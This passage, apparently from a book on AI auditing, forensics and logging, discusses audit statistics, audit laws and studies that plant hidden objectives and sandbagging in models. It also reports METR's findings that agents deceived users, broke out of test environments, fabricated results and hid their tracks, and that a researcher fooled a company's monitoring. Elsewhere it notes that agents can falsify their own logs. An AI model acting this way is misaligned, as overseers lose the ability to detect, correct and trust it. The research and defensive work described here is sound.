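She can therefore say with 95 percent confidence that the failure rate is at most about 0.1 percent. A shortcut for calculating this limit, called the rule of three, is to divide 3 by the number of clean trials.

If the assistant goes on to handle ten million complaints, a failure rate of 0.1 percent would mean 10,000 improper refunds. Even a rate of one in 100,000 would produce about 100, and an audit of this size would find no failures 97 percent of the time. The clean audit and the sofa refund can therefore both be genuine. To lower the upper limit to one expected failure in ten million uses, the auditor would need about 30 million clean trials.

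An assistant that makes no unauthorised transfers in 3,000 tests may still make them at a low rate, so a provider's lawyer can't use the tests to rule out a transfer. Nor does a transfer prove that the auditor was careless. To show that, a client would have to find fault with how she chose her sample or described its limits.

The sample matters because the calculation assumes that the trials are random draws from real use. If every test complaint has the right purchase date, even a million clean trials provide no evidence about what happens when the date is wrong. If 2 percent of real complaints have a wrong date and the auditor uses all 3,000 trials on those, a clean result puts an upper bound of 0.1 percent on their failure rate, or at most 200 improper refunds in ten million complaints overall, but she learns nothing about the other 98 percent.

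A system can also pass an audit despite failing a trial. If the assistant issues one improper refund in 3,000 trials, the upper limit on its rate of improper refunds rises to about 0.16 percent, still below the shop's criterion of one in 500, or 0.2 percent. The auditor can report that the assistant meets the criterion, but an investigator's entire case may concern that one refund.

### Internal auditors, outsiders and access

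Auditors can examine a model, an application built on it or the organisation responsible for it. In the invented case of a financial firm whose assistant promotes a fraudulent product, a model audit would test the provider's model, perhaps by checking whether it recommends known frauds. An application audit would test the whole assistant, including its document store, transaction tool and policy checks. Auditors of the firm might ask who reviews the assistant's advice, and how often. The assistant steered clients towards the product for several weeks before anyone noticed, and probably only the audit of the firm would have revealed that nobody was checking its advice.

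Brundage and colleagues call it an "abstraction error" to judge overall risk from one component tested in isolation. They want auditors to examine a developer's computing hardware and governance as well as its models, partly because a model can do harm inside the company without going on sale. Their proposal covers only developers of the most advanced systems, but they argue that an audit of a company further down the supply chain would be fully credible only if someone had also audited the model it uses. By that standard, the financial firm can't get a fully credible audit until someone has audited its provider's model.

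Internal auditors work for the organisation they examine. *Closing the AI Accountability Gap* (Raji, Smart and colleagues, 2020) gave companies an early end-to-end procedure for such audits, based partly on practice in aerospace, medicine and finance. The auditors define the scope, map the people and processes involved, collect documents, test the system, and then weigh the risks before the company decides whether to launch. Internal auditors can examine an unreleased product and question the engineers who built it, but their employer usually wants to launch it.

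External auditors are more independent but have often had little access. In *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024), Casper, Ezell and colleagues argued that auditors who can only query a model will miss too much. With access to its internals, they could mount stronger attacks, study its computations and fine-tune it to bring out abilities that ordinary questions don't reveal. The paper also called for giving auditors documentation, code, data and the developer's own test results. Developers worry about leaks of trade secrets and model weights, so the paper suggested safeguards such as having auditors work on the developer's premises.

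Frontier AI Auditing, by Brundage, Casper and many others, divides audits into four assurance levels. At the lower levels, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them. At the highest, they could rule out significant deception by the company. Brundage and colleagues describe the first level as the peak of current practice and recommend the second as a near-term goal for the leading developers. They think the top two are not yet feasible.

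An auditor at the first of those levels can take some company statements on trust, provided that she makes this clear in her report. A forensic investigator has to consider from the start that whoever holds the evidence may be hiding something. Even when nobody has the means to rule out deception, she has to address the possibility in her analysis.

Access has improved in some places. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that in November 2026 OpenAI agreed to let four outside organisations assess its work. Depending on the assessment, they may see source code, training data, monitoring systems and saved copies of models, and talk to the engineers responsible. Apollo Research, which studies deception by AI systems, will examine whether models could secretly work against their developers and whether existing safeguards would detect it. Transluce, a research lab,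 will look for gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. METR will assess alignment and monitoring during OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results.

Goodfire will analyse models as OpenAI trains them. ITPro reports that Goodfire's main audience is OpenAI's researchers, although Goodfire will also publish its findings. That sounds closer to debugging than to auditing, because the aim is to help the engineers rather than to tell outsiders whether the company meets a standard. OpenAI connected the agreements to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement in which it promised independent assessments of its safety controls.

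### The Illinois audit law

Illinois has gone further and made audits compulsory. In July 2026 its governor signed the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. From 1 January 2028, the Act requires large developers to hire an independent third party every year to audit their compliance with its section on safety frameworks. The requirement covers developers that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations and had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year.

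Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) notes that California and New York have no equivalent requirement. Only the Illinois attorney general can enforce the Act. A first violation can cost a developer up to $1 million, and later ones up to $3 million. According to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026), the delay before audits begin gives developers time to build compliance programmes and combine them with any they already have for California and New York.

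A developer writes many of the criteria for its own audit. The Act requires it to publish and follow a framework covering ten subjects, including how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks, protects unreleased models from theft and responds to critical safety incidents. But the developer chooses its own thresholds for deciding that a model could pose a catastrophic risk, so a cautious developer may face a stricter audit than a careless one. Brundage and colleagues would let auditors define criteria instead of merely checking the company's choices.

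The auditor must report whether the developer substantially complied, explain any material deviations and assess its internal controls. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other. The developer pays for the audit but can't make payment depend on the result. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days of receiving it. Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* compares these auditors to financial accounting firms, and the rules on payment and independence support the comparison.

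The Illinois General Assembly gave auditors access to everything reasonably necessary for their work, including unredacted versions of published documents. But a developer can require them to read this material on the premises and forbid them to copy it, remove it or take notes. An auditor may still reach a sound opinion under those conditions, but a forensic investigator would struggle, because her opponent could demand to examine the same evidence months later and she would have no copy to produce.

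The Act also requires a developer to report a critical safety incident within 72 hours of learning enough to reasonably believe that one has occurred. The report has much the same contents as in California. The duty to report is in a different section from the one that auditors must check, so a late report would fall outside the compulsory audit if a court read the Act literally. The auditor would still check whether the developer had followed its framework's incident procedure, and could find that it had even if nobody ever discovered the cause of the incident.

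### Do audits come before deployment?

Auditing can take place before or after deployment, although Dehghantanha and Homayoun claim that it takes place before. Their claim fits the procedure of Raji and colleagues fairly well, because that procedure was meant to catch problems before launch. But *Gender Shades* (2018), by Buolamwini and Gebru, tested commercial products already on the market that guessed people's gender from photographs. The products misclassified up to 34.7 percent of darker-skinned women, compared with at most 0.8 percent of lighter-skinned men.

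The annual audits in Illinois will also cover developers whose models are already in use. Like financial audits, they will review what the company has done. Brundage and colleagues want audits throughout development and deployment, with continuous automated checks of whatever changes quickly and extra reviews after major events, including serious incidents. Auditing therefore can't be defined as a pre-deployment activity, since an audit can be prompted by an incident.

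A better test is where the question comes from. An auditor takes the question from the criteria and can ask it whether or not anything has gone wrong, while an investigator takes it from an event. Suppose a regulator orders an audit of the financial firm's policy checks for the weeks around the unauthorised transaction. The audit is retrospective, concerns a particular incident and could end up in court. If the criterion is that the checks run as the firm configured them, the firm passes, because in this invented case they did. The regulator still doesn't know why the assistant made the transaction.

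The same inquiry can involve both forensics and auditing. An investigator deciding whether a firm was negligent has to compare its conduct with a standard of reasonable care, which is much like an audit. The US National Transportation Safety Board did both when it reconstructed the 2018 Uber crash and judged the company's safety procedures.

Audits and forensic investigations also differ in how long their conclusions stay valid. Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks if the developer changes the model or the software around it. They recommend that auditors state the conditions each finding depends on and withdraw it automatically once those conditions no longer hold. Krywko, in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, adds that the systems are developing faster than the methods for evaluating them. A forensic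 finding doesn't expire when the system changes. If the assistant transferred a client's savings on 3 March, that remains true after the provider retires the model, although new evidence could show that the investigator was wrong about the cause.

An expired audit may still be useful to an investigator. If the auditor kept her test questions, the answers and a record of the configuration, the investigator can put the same questions to the current model and see whether its behaviour has changed. Auditors would have to keep that material in a form that others can check, which would be difficult if the developer forbids copying.

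### Searching for a planted objective

An alignment audit searches a model for hidden or unintended behaviour, so the auditor doesn't know in advance what she might find and has no list of forbidden acts to check. Her criterion is broad, roughly that the model shouldn't be pursuing anything its developers would object to. The search looks much more like detective work than an audit of a refund policy does.

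In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) tested whether such a search could succeed. They gave a model from the AI company Anthropic an objective that it would try to conceal. Developers often train models with a reward model, a program that scores their answers. The researchers trained their model on documents describing 52 invented biases of reward models, such as a preference for recipes that contain chocolate, and then trained it to exploit most of these biases and avoid admitting it. The model also began to exploit biases it had only read about, which suggested that it had adopted the general objective of pleasing reward models.

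Four teams had three days to look for worrying behaviour in the model and its cause. They knew neither the objective nor how the researchers had instilled it. Three teams had the weights and the training data, and all three found the objective. Their successful methods included searching the training data, using attacks that made the model reveal information, and applying an interpretability technique that breaks the model's activations down into recognisable features. The fourth team could only query the model and did not find the objective.

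The result supports Casper's argument for deeper access, but only weakly. One failed team is a very small sample, and the successful teams had both the weights and the data. The data contained documents describing the invented biases. A developer who had produced a hidden objective by accident probably wouldn't have left such an explicit clue.

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) ran a much larger test. They prepared 56 models, each with one of 14 planted behaviours, such as flattering users or secretly favouring a country, and trained them not to confess. An AI agent investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. With ordinary chat alone, it identified the behaviour in 35.5 percent of runs. The best tool raised that to 58.0 percent. With this tool, another model wrote many varied openings, which the target continued as plain text rather than as a conversation.

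Tools that examine a model's internals did worse than this, although they helped with some models. They raised the average success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 percent on models that had learned the planted behaviour from descriptive documents and received the milder training against confession. They made little difference on models that had learned it from example conversations. One technique, which pushed the model's activations towards honesty, reduced the overall success rate to 22.3 percent.

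This complicates the case for white-box access but doesn't refute it. The agent was a fairly small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, and Sheshadri and colleagues found that it sometimes failed to use helpful evidence because it ignored a tool, overlooked relevant results among irrelevant ones or didn't turn a clue into a hypothesis. The agent also had no access to the training data, which all three winning teams had in 2025. The best tool required a way of prompting that many commercial chat services don't offer, so even an auditor who never looks inside a model may need the provider's help.

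The scoring was generous too. The agent submitted ten predictions after each run and succeeded if any of them was right. An investigator couldn't give a court ten explanations of a transfer and claim success because one was correct. Every model also had a planted behaviour, so the benchmark couldn't show how often the agent would report one in a model that had none.

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) included some models that did not sandbag. A model sandbags when it hides its abilities, for instance by deliberately failing a test of dangerous knowledge. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, ran the experiment with outside partners. One team prepared five models, two of which underperformed on certain tests unless the prompt contained a password. The other three did not sandbag but had odd habits, such as overusing double negatives, that might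 make them look suspicious.

A second team of three or four people had 160 person-hours to identify the sandbaggers. In this phase, they could read transcripts, try different prompts and use probes to look for signs of deception in the models' activations. They caught one sandbagger, missed the other and wrongly flagged all three honest models. The probes had correctly flagged a sandbagger but also raised false alarms, and the team found it hard to know when to trust them.

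The team then had another 80 hours in which they could also train the models. Training on a single worked example from the relevant test was enough to restore a sandbagger's full performance, which exposed the sandbagger they had missed. But the same training sometimes improved honest models too, and the team still classified only two of the five models correctly. Taylor and colleagues conclude that developers can remove sandbagging more easily than they can detect it. They caution that ten models, including those from a practice round, and a single team are too few to estimate general error rates.

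All these exercises resemble investigations, since people gather clues, form hypotheses and reach a conclusion. But they are tests of methods, because the researchers planted the behaviour themselves and the teams' answers can be graded against it. After a real incident nobody has a known answer to check against, and an investigator whose explanation is wrong may never find out. The teams also had to say what a model was disposed to do, not why it did something on a particular day.

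Forensics still needs such tests, because they can supply the error rates US courts ask about when screening expert evidence. An expert who used the methods from the first phase of the sandbagging game would have to admit that most of the accusations there were wrong. She could argue that the researchers had built the honest models to mislead people and that her own case was easier, but she would need evidence for that. How well an error rate applies to a real case depends on how closely the planted faults resemble naturally occurring ones.

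### METR's Frontier Risk Report

The hardest assessment to classify is METR's Frontier Risk Report of May 2026. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), the risk report covered the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and drew on confidential information about how the companies used them. METR assessed whether AI agents working inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. It asked what the agents could do, whether they would attempt something harmful, and whether safeguards would stop them.

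METR concluded that the agents plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small rogue deployment. They could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation by the company, or kept one going if the company made a serious effort to shut it down. METR expected more robust rogue deployments to become substantially more plausible within months.

Much of METR's assessment resembles an audit. METR chose its questions in advance, put them to four companies and tested controls directly. One of its researchers spent several weeks inside Anthropic playing the part of a misbehaving model, and disabled or fooled the company's monitoring software with modest effort. METR said Anthropic would have caught the attempt almost immediately if it had also monitored the researcher's notes. METR thinks repeating company-wide assessments at intervals is more promising than assessing each model when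 it goes on sale.

But in the terms of Brundage and colleagues, METR's report is mostly an evaluation of risk. It did not judge the companies against a standard they could pass or fail. The report also looked back at specific incidents. The Decoder's *METR urges independent root-cause investigations into AI agent misbehavior* reports 44 in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions. Some agents broke out of test environments, and others fabricated results or tried to hide what they had done. The incidents came from public reports, private disclosures by the companies and METR's own tests. METR rated them by how far the agent knowingly overstepped its limits and how much it did to avoid detection.

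METR used the incidents as evidence about what agents tend to do. It found that agents facing hard tasks routinely deceived people or overstepped their limits to complete the tasks or appear to have completed them. It knew of no case outside artificial scenarios in which an agent had taken egregious action to gain long-term power. If METR had misread two of the 44 incidents, these conclusions would probably still hold, but the same mistake would ruin an investigation into either incident.

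The incidents don't give a failure rate either. Nobody knows how many tasks the agents completed in the same period or how many incidents went unnoticed, and the companies chose what to disclose privately. Some of METR's conclusions don't depend on a rate, since one well-documented example is enough to show that agents are capable of hiding their tracks. But METR would have needed something more like the auditor's random sample to show that they rarely do so.

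METR treats this kind of assessment and an investigation as separate jobs. In July 2026, after OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, METR proposed that companies log all such incidents and investigate the worst ones in depth. Independent researchers would lead or at least review the investigations. According to The Decoder, they would establish which models took part, under what conditions and with what safeguards, and how the agents' reasoning developed. They would then try to trace the behaviour to particular training runs and judge whether the developer's planned fixes would address the cause.

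For that, they would need to run the models involved, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data for similar incidents. Ideally, they would also retrain the models without parts of that data. METR expects a full investigation to take weeks or months. If each took three weeks, one team would need more than two and a half years to investigate the 44 incidents in the Frontier Risk Report. By then, the companies would probably have replaced every model involved.

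## Observability: when operating records become evidence

An investigator who asks for complete transcripts can get only what engineers decided to record before anything went wrong. Engineers make those decisions as part of observability, usually with slow answers and rising bills in mind rather than lawsuits. An online shop may therefore have good records of how its AI assistant performs but still be unable to show why the assistant refunded 900 euros for a sofa.

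### From control theory to software

The engineer Rudolf Kalman introduced observability into control theory around 1960. A system is observable if someone can work out its internal state from its outputs alone. For example, the state of a cart rolling along a straight track at constant speed consists of its position and its speed. If a sensor puts the cart at 3 metres and then, one second later, at 5 metres, the speed must be 2 metres per second. Two position readings give the whole state, so the cart is observable. If the sensor measures only speed, the cart is not observable, because no number of readings will reveal its position.

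Kalman's test applies to any linear system. Suppose the state *x* changes at each step according to *x*(*k* + 1) = *A* *x*(*k*), and the sensor readings are *y*(*k*) = *C* *x*(*k*). The test stacks the matrices *C*, *CA*, *CA*², up to *CA*ⁿ⁻¹, where *n* is the number of variables in the state. The system is observable if the stack has rank *n*, meaning the readings supply *n* independent equations for *n* unknowns. Position readings give two independent equations for the cart, while speed readings give the same equation twice.

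Software engineers adopted the word "observability" in the 2010s, when a single click on a website could send a request through dozens of programs on different machines. In 2010, Google described Dapper, an internal system that gave a request an identifier that travelled with it from program to program, so engineers could see where it had been delayed. Dapper's first production version recorded about one request in 1,024. OpenTelemetry, an open-source project founded in 2019, now provides common formats for this kind of record.

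Observability has a weaker meaning in software than in control theory. Kalman assumed that the equations linking a system's state to its output are known, and nobody has such equations for a large language model. The same transcript may result from either a poisoned training example or a misleading document. More transcripts of the same kind might not distinguish the two causes, just as more readings of a cart's speed don't reveal its position.

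### What engineers record about an agent

A trace consists of spans, each of which records one operation and when it started and ended. In the coding assistant example in OpenTelemetry's *Inside the LLM Call*, one span covers the agent's whole run, and beneath it are separate spans for each model call and each tool use. The metrics include response times and token counts, so engineers can estimate what each request costs. The article begins with an engineer who wants to know why an agent took 45 seconds to answer a simple question, and these records are a good way to find out.

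OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* defines what each span should contain. Much of what an investigator would want is optional.

| Operation | What engineers usually get | What they get only if they switch it on |
|---|---|---|
| Model call | Model name, settings such as temperature, token counts, the reason the model stopped | System prompt, chat history, the model's answer |
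| Tool call | Name of the tool, an identifier for the call | The arguments the agent supplied, the result it got back |
| Document retrieval | An identifier for the document store | The search query, the documents returned |

With the default settings, the shop's trace would show that the assistant used its refund tool and how long that took, but not the refund amount, the customer's message or the purchase date the assistant relied on.

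OpenTelemetry gives three reasons for leaving the content out: storage costs, regulation, and letting engineers see operating data without customers' data. It suggests recording content on spans where volumes are manageable and privacy rules allow, for instance while testing a product. For busy production systems, it recommends storing the content separately, under tighter access controls, and putting a reference to it on the span. That arrangement would also work for an investigator, provided the references survive. But the page still lists a standard way of recording those references as work to be done.

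The conventions are unfinished in other ways. *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* (Wang, 2026) reports that the project moved them to a separate repository in June 2026 so that they could develop at their own pace. In late August, they still had "Development" status and no official release. They now also cover planning steps, workflows and the Model Context Protocol, a standard way of connecting models to tools.

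Field names have changed too. Greptime (2026) lists changes in every release from 1.37 to 1.41, including a new name for the field that identifies the provider. To avoid breaking existing software, OpenTelemetry said that programs using version 1.36 or earlier should keep the old names by default. Two parts of a company's system can therefore record the same fact under different names, and an investigator who searches for only one name may wrongly conclude that a record doesn't exist.

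### How sampling loses an incident

Engineers often keep only a sample of traces, because a sample is enough to answer most of their questions. Suppose the financial firm's assistant handles a million sessions a month and the firm keeps each with an independent probability of 10 percent. If 2 percent of all sessions end in an error, the error rate among the roughly 100,000 kept sessions will usually be within 0.1 percentage points of that figure.

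Now suppose an incident extends over three sessions. In the first, the assistant reads a misleading document and saves a note about it. In the second, it uses the note to recommend a fraudulent product. In the third, it transfers the client's savings. The chances of finding these sessions in the firm's records are as follows:

- all three: 0.1³ = 0.1 percent
- exactly two: 3 × 0.1² × 0.9 = 2.7 percent
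- exactly one: 3 × 0.1 × 0.9² = 24.3 percent
- none: 0.9³ = 72.9 percent.

The complete record of the incident survives one time in a thousand. If the investigator finds any part of it, there is a more than 99 percent chance that another part is missing. A partial record can also mislead her. If only the third session survives, she sees a transfer based on an old note but not where the note came from, so she might blame the model for something that began with a document.

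To have a 95 percent chance of keeping all three sessions, the firm would have to keep each session with a probability of 98.3 percent. It would do better to sample clients instead of sessions. If it chose 10 percent of clients at random and kept all their sessions, it would have a 10 percent chance of keeping this whole incident. That is a hundred times the chance it would have by sampling 10 percent of sessions, for about the same storage. It could still lose parts of an incident that involved several clients.

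The firm could also keep every session that contains a transfer, but at the start of a session it can't tell whether one will occur. When the agent calls a model, the fields that OpenTelemetry recommends making available for that decision are the operation type, provider, model and server. If the firm waits until the session ends, it will keep the third session, but it may already have discarded the first two. To keep all three, it would have to hold every session for a while and, once a transfer occurred, save that client's earlier ones.

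### Other ways in which records fail

Even a complete record may be deleted before anyone knows to look at it. In *When the AI lies to its own logs*, the security practitioner Andrea Fortuna puts typical retention at seven to 30 days in many deployments, but gives no source. With seven days' retention, the financial firm whose assistant steered clients toward a fraudulent product for several weeks would have lost its records of the start of the incident before it discovered the problem.

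Redaction protects clients but can remove the fact in dispute. If a filter replaces every account number with the same placeholder, the investigator can't tell whether the assistant sent the money to the client's other account or to a stranger's. The firm could replace each number with a code calculated from the number and a secret key. The same account would always produce the same code, so she could match accounts without reading the numbers. OpenTelemetry lets programs filter, shorten or alter messages before storing them, so she also needs to know which of these changes were being made at the time.

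Context can be missing even when the firm has switched on every option. For a document retrieval, the conventions call for at least each document's identifier and a relevance score. With these, an investigator could establish whether the assistant retrieved the suspect document instead of having to estimate it. But somebody may have edited the document since, so the firm also needs to keep old versions to establish what it said. Wang also notes that companies often record all their model traffic at a single gateway program, which can't capture planning or tool use inside the application.

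Clocks are another weak point, because those on different machines rarely agree exactly. Suppose the policy server's timestamp for approving a transfer is 200 milliseconds earlier than the assistant's timestamp for making it. If the policy server's clock was 300 milliseconds behind the assistant's, the approval actually came 100 milliseconds after the transfer, so the check didn't control it. An engineer looking into a 45-second delay could ignore the discrepancy. A trace can help, since it shows which operation started which, and an operation can't begin before the one that started it. Without such a link between the approval and the transfer, the investigator has to find out how far apart the two clocks were.

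The agent may also be able to alter its own logs. Fortuna warns that manipulated agents can suppress or falsify records, and he would treat any log that an agent can write to as untrusted. Attackers can tamper with an ordinary program's logs too, but an agent may itself have the means to do so and, if somebody has misled it, instructions to do so. The firm should therefore send a copy of each record straight to a separate system where the agent has no permission to change or delete anything.

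### Turning telemetry into evidence

To rely on logs and traces as evidence, an investigator has to establish five things.

| Property | What she has to show | What helps |
|---|---|---|
| Integrity | Nobody changed the record after the system wrote it | Digests, signatures and copies outside the agent's reach |
| Completeness | Nothing relevant is missing, or she knows what is | Numbered records, which make gaps visible, and a written sampling rule |
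| Identity | Which model and configuration produced the answer | Model version attestation |
| Time | When the events happened, and in what order | Synchronised clocks and signed timestamps from an outside service |
| Custody | Who held the record and what they did with it | Restricted access and a log of every transfer |

Identity is the hardest to establish with current telemetry. OpenTelemetry's conventions include a field for the exact name of the model that answered, but Ristea and Mavroudis found that such names don't identify a stable configuration. OpenTelemetry also notes that the provider field reflects the recording program's "best knowledge" and may be wrong. The provider field names the service the program appears to be calling, and that service may pass requests to another company's model.

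US courts admit routine operating records more readily than records a company makes for a dispute, because the business itself relies on its routine records. In *Palmer v. Hoffman* (1943), a railway wanted to defend itself with a statement about a crash that it had taken from the train driver afterwards. The Supreme Court refused to treat the statement as a routine business record, because the railway needed it for lawsuits rather than for running trains. A firm that logs every transfer in the same way, whether or not anything has gone wrong, is in a better position than one that starts keeping careful records after a client complains.

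### A correct answer without support

Even intact records may lack the link that a finding depends on. *Correct Answers, Unsupported Findings* (Yun, Kim and colleagues, 2026) studied this using saved runs from AgentDojo, a collection of tests for AI agents. The runs came from its banking tasks, in which an agent works for the customer of a simulated bank. Before using a tool, each agent listed the inputs it was relying on, as the researchers had asked, with short labels such as "in-3".

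In one run, an agent read a bill containing an account number and then sent money to that account, citing "in-3". An investigator could search the earlier records for the account number and find it in the bill. To establish which record the agent cited, she would also need a table showing that "in-3" was the bill. Yun and colleagues call this link between a label and a record a binding. Without it, she can only guess that "in-3" refers to the bill.

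They selected 64 cases by a fixed rule and gave each to two language models, GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 4.6, with and without the table. The models could answer that the evidence was insufficient. Without the table, this was the right answer in 28 cases, because nobody could properly identify the cited record.

| The 28 cases that needed the table | Sonnet | Luna |
|---|---|---|
| Without it: correctly declined to answer | 2 | 7 |
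| Without it: made an unsupported claim | 26 | 21 |
| Unsupported claims that happened to be true | 22 | 12 |
| With it: gave a supported and correct answer | 24 | 21 |

A test that checked only whether the answers were true would have missed most of the problem. Across all 64 cases, the table increased the number of Sonnet's answers that matched the full record from 46 to 49, but it increased the number justified by the evidence Sonnet had seen from 26 to 49. A second model would not have been a reliable check either, because both models gave the same true but unsupported answer in 11 cases.

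This standard still allows investigators to draw inferences from incomplete records, as they do every day, but they should label them as inferences and state how reliable such inferences are. If only one earlier record contains the account number, for example, it is reasonable to suspect that the agent meant that record. Sonnet stated the link as a fact. Although 22 of its 26 unsupported claims were true, a reader couldn't have told them from the four false ones.

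Even with the table, each model still gave 15 unjustified answers in the 64 cases. A simple program that matched text and looked up labels got all 64 right, with or without the table, and declined to answer when it should have. An investigator should use such a program for questions that can be settled this way and keep the language model for work that requires interpretation.

Yun and colleagues studied one simulated bank and deliberately removed the tables, so their study doesn't estimate how often real systems lose these links. They also didn't test human investigators. Even a perfect binding shows only what the agent cited, not that the bill caused the payment, since an agent may cite one document and act on another.

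### Sealing exchanges between agents

Records are harder to defend when the agents belong to different organisations. Suppose the shop's assistant asks a courier company's agent for a delivery date, gets a wrong date and refunds the sofa. Each company has its own logs and a reason to blame the other. The Agent2Agent (A2A) protocol standardises how such agents find each other and exchange tasks, but doesn't provide sealed records for an investigator.

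Alshammari, Assiri and Bahsi (2026), in *A2A-ForensicTrace*, propose a way to add them. Their software works in four steps:

1. It captures selected parts of an exchange, such as the description an agent publishes of its abilities, the request, the response and any file sent in return.
2. It turns these into standard records and works out how they are connected, for instance which request produced which response.
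3. It computes a digest of every record and every connection, combines the digests in pairs, and repeats this until a single digest, called the root, remains. A change to any record changes the root.
4. It signs a receipt containing the root, a digest of the whole file and details of the incident.

An investigator can check the result later without access to either company's systems. She verifies the signature with a key she already trusts, recomputes the digests and compares them with the receipt. If they match, the software checks whether the records and connections are complete enough to interpret. It then applies six rules, including one that flags an agent for using an ability it hadn't declared and one that flags it for fetching data from a forbidden address. The software can also report that the evidence is inconclusive.

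Alshammari and colleagues tested the system in 240 runs. For each rule, they staged 20 runs in which the problem occurred and 20 similar ones in which it didn't, with a small language model choosing the agent's actions. The system flagged all 120 problems, identified the right record each time and raised no false alarms. A typical check took less than two milliseconds.

The perfect score across 240 runs is weaker evidence than it would be across 240 separate situations, because there were only 12 situations and the model chose the same action all 20 times in each. The researchers also designed both the situations and the rules. They report 95 percent confidence intervals, including an upper limit of 3.1 percent for false alarms, but caution against generalising from them. They did not systematically alter sealed files to test whether the software detected the changes, so the case for detecting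 tampering rests more on the cryptography, which is well understood, than on this experiment.

Sealing protects a record only after it is signed. If the capture program missed a message or recorded a false one, the software would seal the mistake too. Alshammari and colleagues accept that a valid receipt can't establish whether the trace is complete, whether it reflects what happened, who was responsible or why an agent acted. Their study also doesn't cover custody, trusted timestamps or the synchronisation of the two companies' clocks. In the sofa case, sealed records could show that nobody had changed the recorded delivery date after signing, but not where the error came from.

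### Articles 12 and 19 of the EU AI Act

Under the EU's AI Act, companies will no longer have full discretion over logging for some systems. Article 12 requires high-risk systems to be capable of recording events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must cover events that help identify risks and substantial modifications, and they must support the monitoring required of providers and deployers once a system is in use.

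The Act is specific about log contents only for systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical traits. Their logs must include at least the start and end of each use, the database the system searched, the input that led to a match, and the people who verified the result. For other systems, such as those that rank job applicants, the provider has to decide which events are relevant. Article 12 doesn't expressly require the provider to store full prompts or seal the logs.

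Article 19 requires providers to keep these logs, when under their control, for a period that suits the system's purpose and for at least six months, unless another law provides otherwise. Article 26 sets the same minimum for deployers. Financial institutions can keep the logs as part of the records that financial law requires.

The Digital Omnibus postponed these and the other duties for high-risk systems until 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment and until 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. An investigator who looks into an incident before the relevant date can't rely on the Act to ensure that logs exist.

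Six months may also be too short. Suppose a recruitment system rejects an applicant in January 2028, and in September she learns that it may have discriminated against her. A provider that keeps logs only for the six-month minimum could have deleted hers in July. She could argue that six months wasn't appropriate to the system's purpose, but winning that argument wouldn't recover the log.

Many AI systems will fall outside these articles. Investment advice isn't on the Act's list of high-risk uses, so the financial firm's assistant probably wouldn't be covered. Separate EU rules require investment firms to keep certain communications about client orders, generally for five years. Dehghantanha and Homayoun expect the Act to improve what an investigator with only deployment records can find, but they note that it doesn't define any form of model version attestation.

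### How much to keep

Forensic readiness means arranging in advance for the records that a later investigation would need. The security consultant John Tan set out the idea in 2001. Its two aims were to collect as much credible evidence as possible and to make investigations cheaper. For AI agents, Fortuna recommends deciding which prompts, retrievals and actions to record before deploying them widely, protecting the records from alteration, and rehearsing an investigation.

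Storing complete records costs less than it might seem, at least for text. If each of the firm's million monthly sessions takes up 200 kilobytes, six months of records come to 1.2 terabytes. At a typical cloud storage price of about two cents per gigabyte a month, storing them costs around 25 dollars a month. Long agent runs with images could easily take a hundred times as much space, and services that make every record instantly searchable charge far more. But an investigator can wait a day for a search, so the firm can keep most of its evidence in cheap storage.

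Privacy is the more serious problem. People tell a financial adviser about their debts, illnesses and divorces. A complete archive exposes all of that to a thief or a curious employee, though almost none of it will ever matter to an investigation. The GDPR, the EU's data protection law, requires companies to keep personal data no longer than necessary for the purpose they hold it for. If that purpose could be the chance that something might go wrong one day, companies could justify keeping almost anything forever.

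Courts can also order companies to keep users' records for lawsuits in which the users aren't parties. In May 2025, a US court hearing a copyright case brought by The New York Times ordered OpenAI to preserve ChatGPT conversations that it would otherwise have deleted, including ones that users had chosen to delete. OpenAI's duty to preserve new conversations ended that September.

Confidentiality creates a different conflict, because a log that would help the client may also reveal the provider's instructions to its model or another customer's business. Combining digests in pairs partly solves this. The firm can prove that one record belongs to a sealed set of a thousand by disclosing only that record and about ten digests. Alshammari and colleagues plan to study this kind of limited disclosure. But the firm could still pick the records that favour it, so a court or a neutral expert might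 have to see the rest.

A sensible compromise is to keep more detailed records when the stakes are higher. The firm could keep basic data about every session, and the full text of a client's sessions from the weeks before a transfer. It could encrypt that text, require two people to approve access, and delete it on a fixed schedule unless somebody reports an incident. The schedule should depend on how long it usually takes to discover incidents. Automated alerts for harmful behaviour can shorten that time, and a firm that notices problems within days can justify deleting the text sooner.

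For small refunds, the shop may need to keep only the amount, the purchase date and the policy rule that the assistant applied. For a 900-euro sofa, it should also keep the conversation until the customer can no longer dispute the refund.

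## Safety monitoring: raising an alarm and establishing a fact

When an online shop's AI assistant issues a 900-euro refund, observability software records it the same way whether or not the customer was entitled to it. A safety monitor has to judge the refund by comparing the assistant's actions with a description of harmful or forbidden behaviour, and it may stop the payment or alert an employee. A monitor can do this job well and still be wrong about most of the cases it flags, so an investigation that starts with an alarm needs other evidence to establish what happened.

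### How a monitor works

A monitor can be a list of rules, a classifier trained on labelled examples, or a second language model with written instructions. It may read the customer's message, the assistant's reply, the assistant's chain of thought, or the action the assistant is about to take. Most monitors turn what they read into a score and compare it with a threshold. Suppose the shop's monitor scores each refund from 0 to 1 for how likely it is to be improper, and the threshold is 0.8. A refund that scores 0.85 triggers an alarm. Lowering the threshold to 0.5 would catch more improper refunds, but it would also delay more refunds to honest customers.

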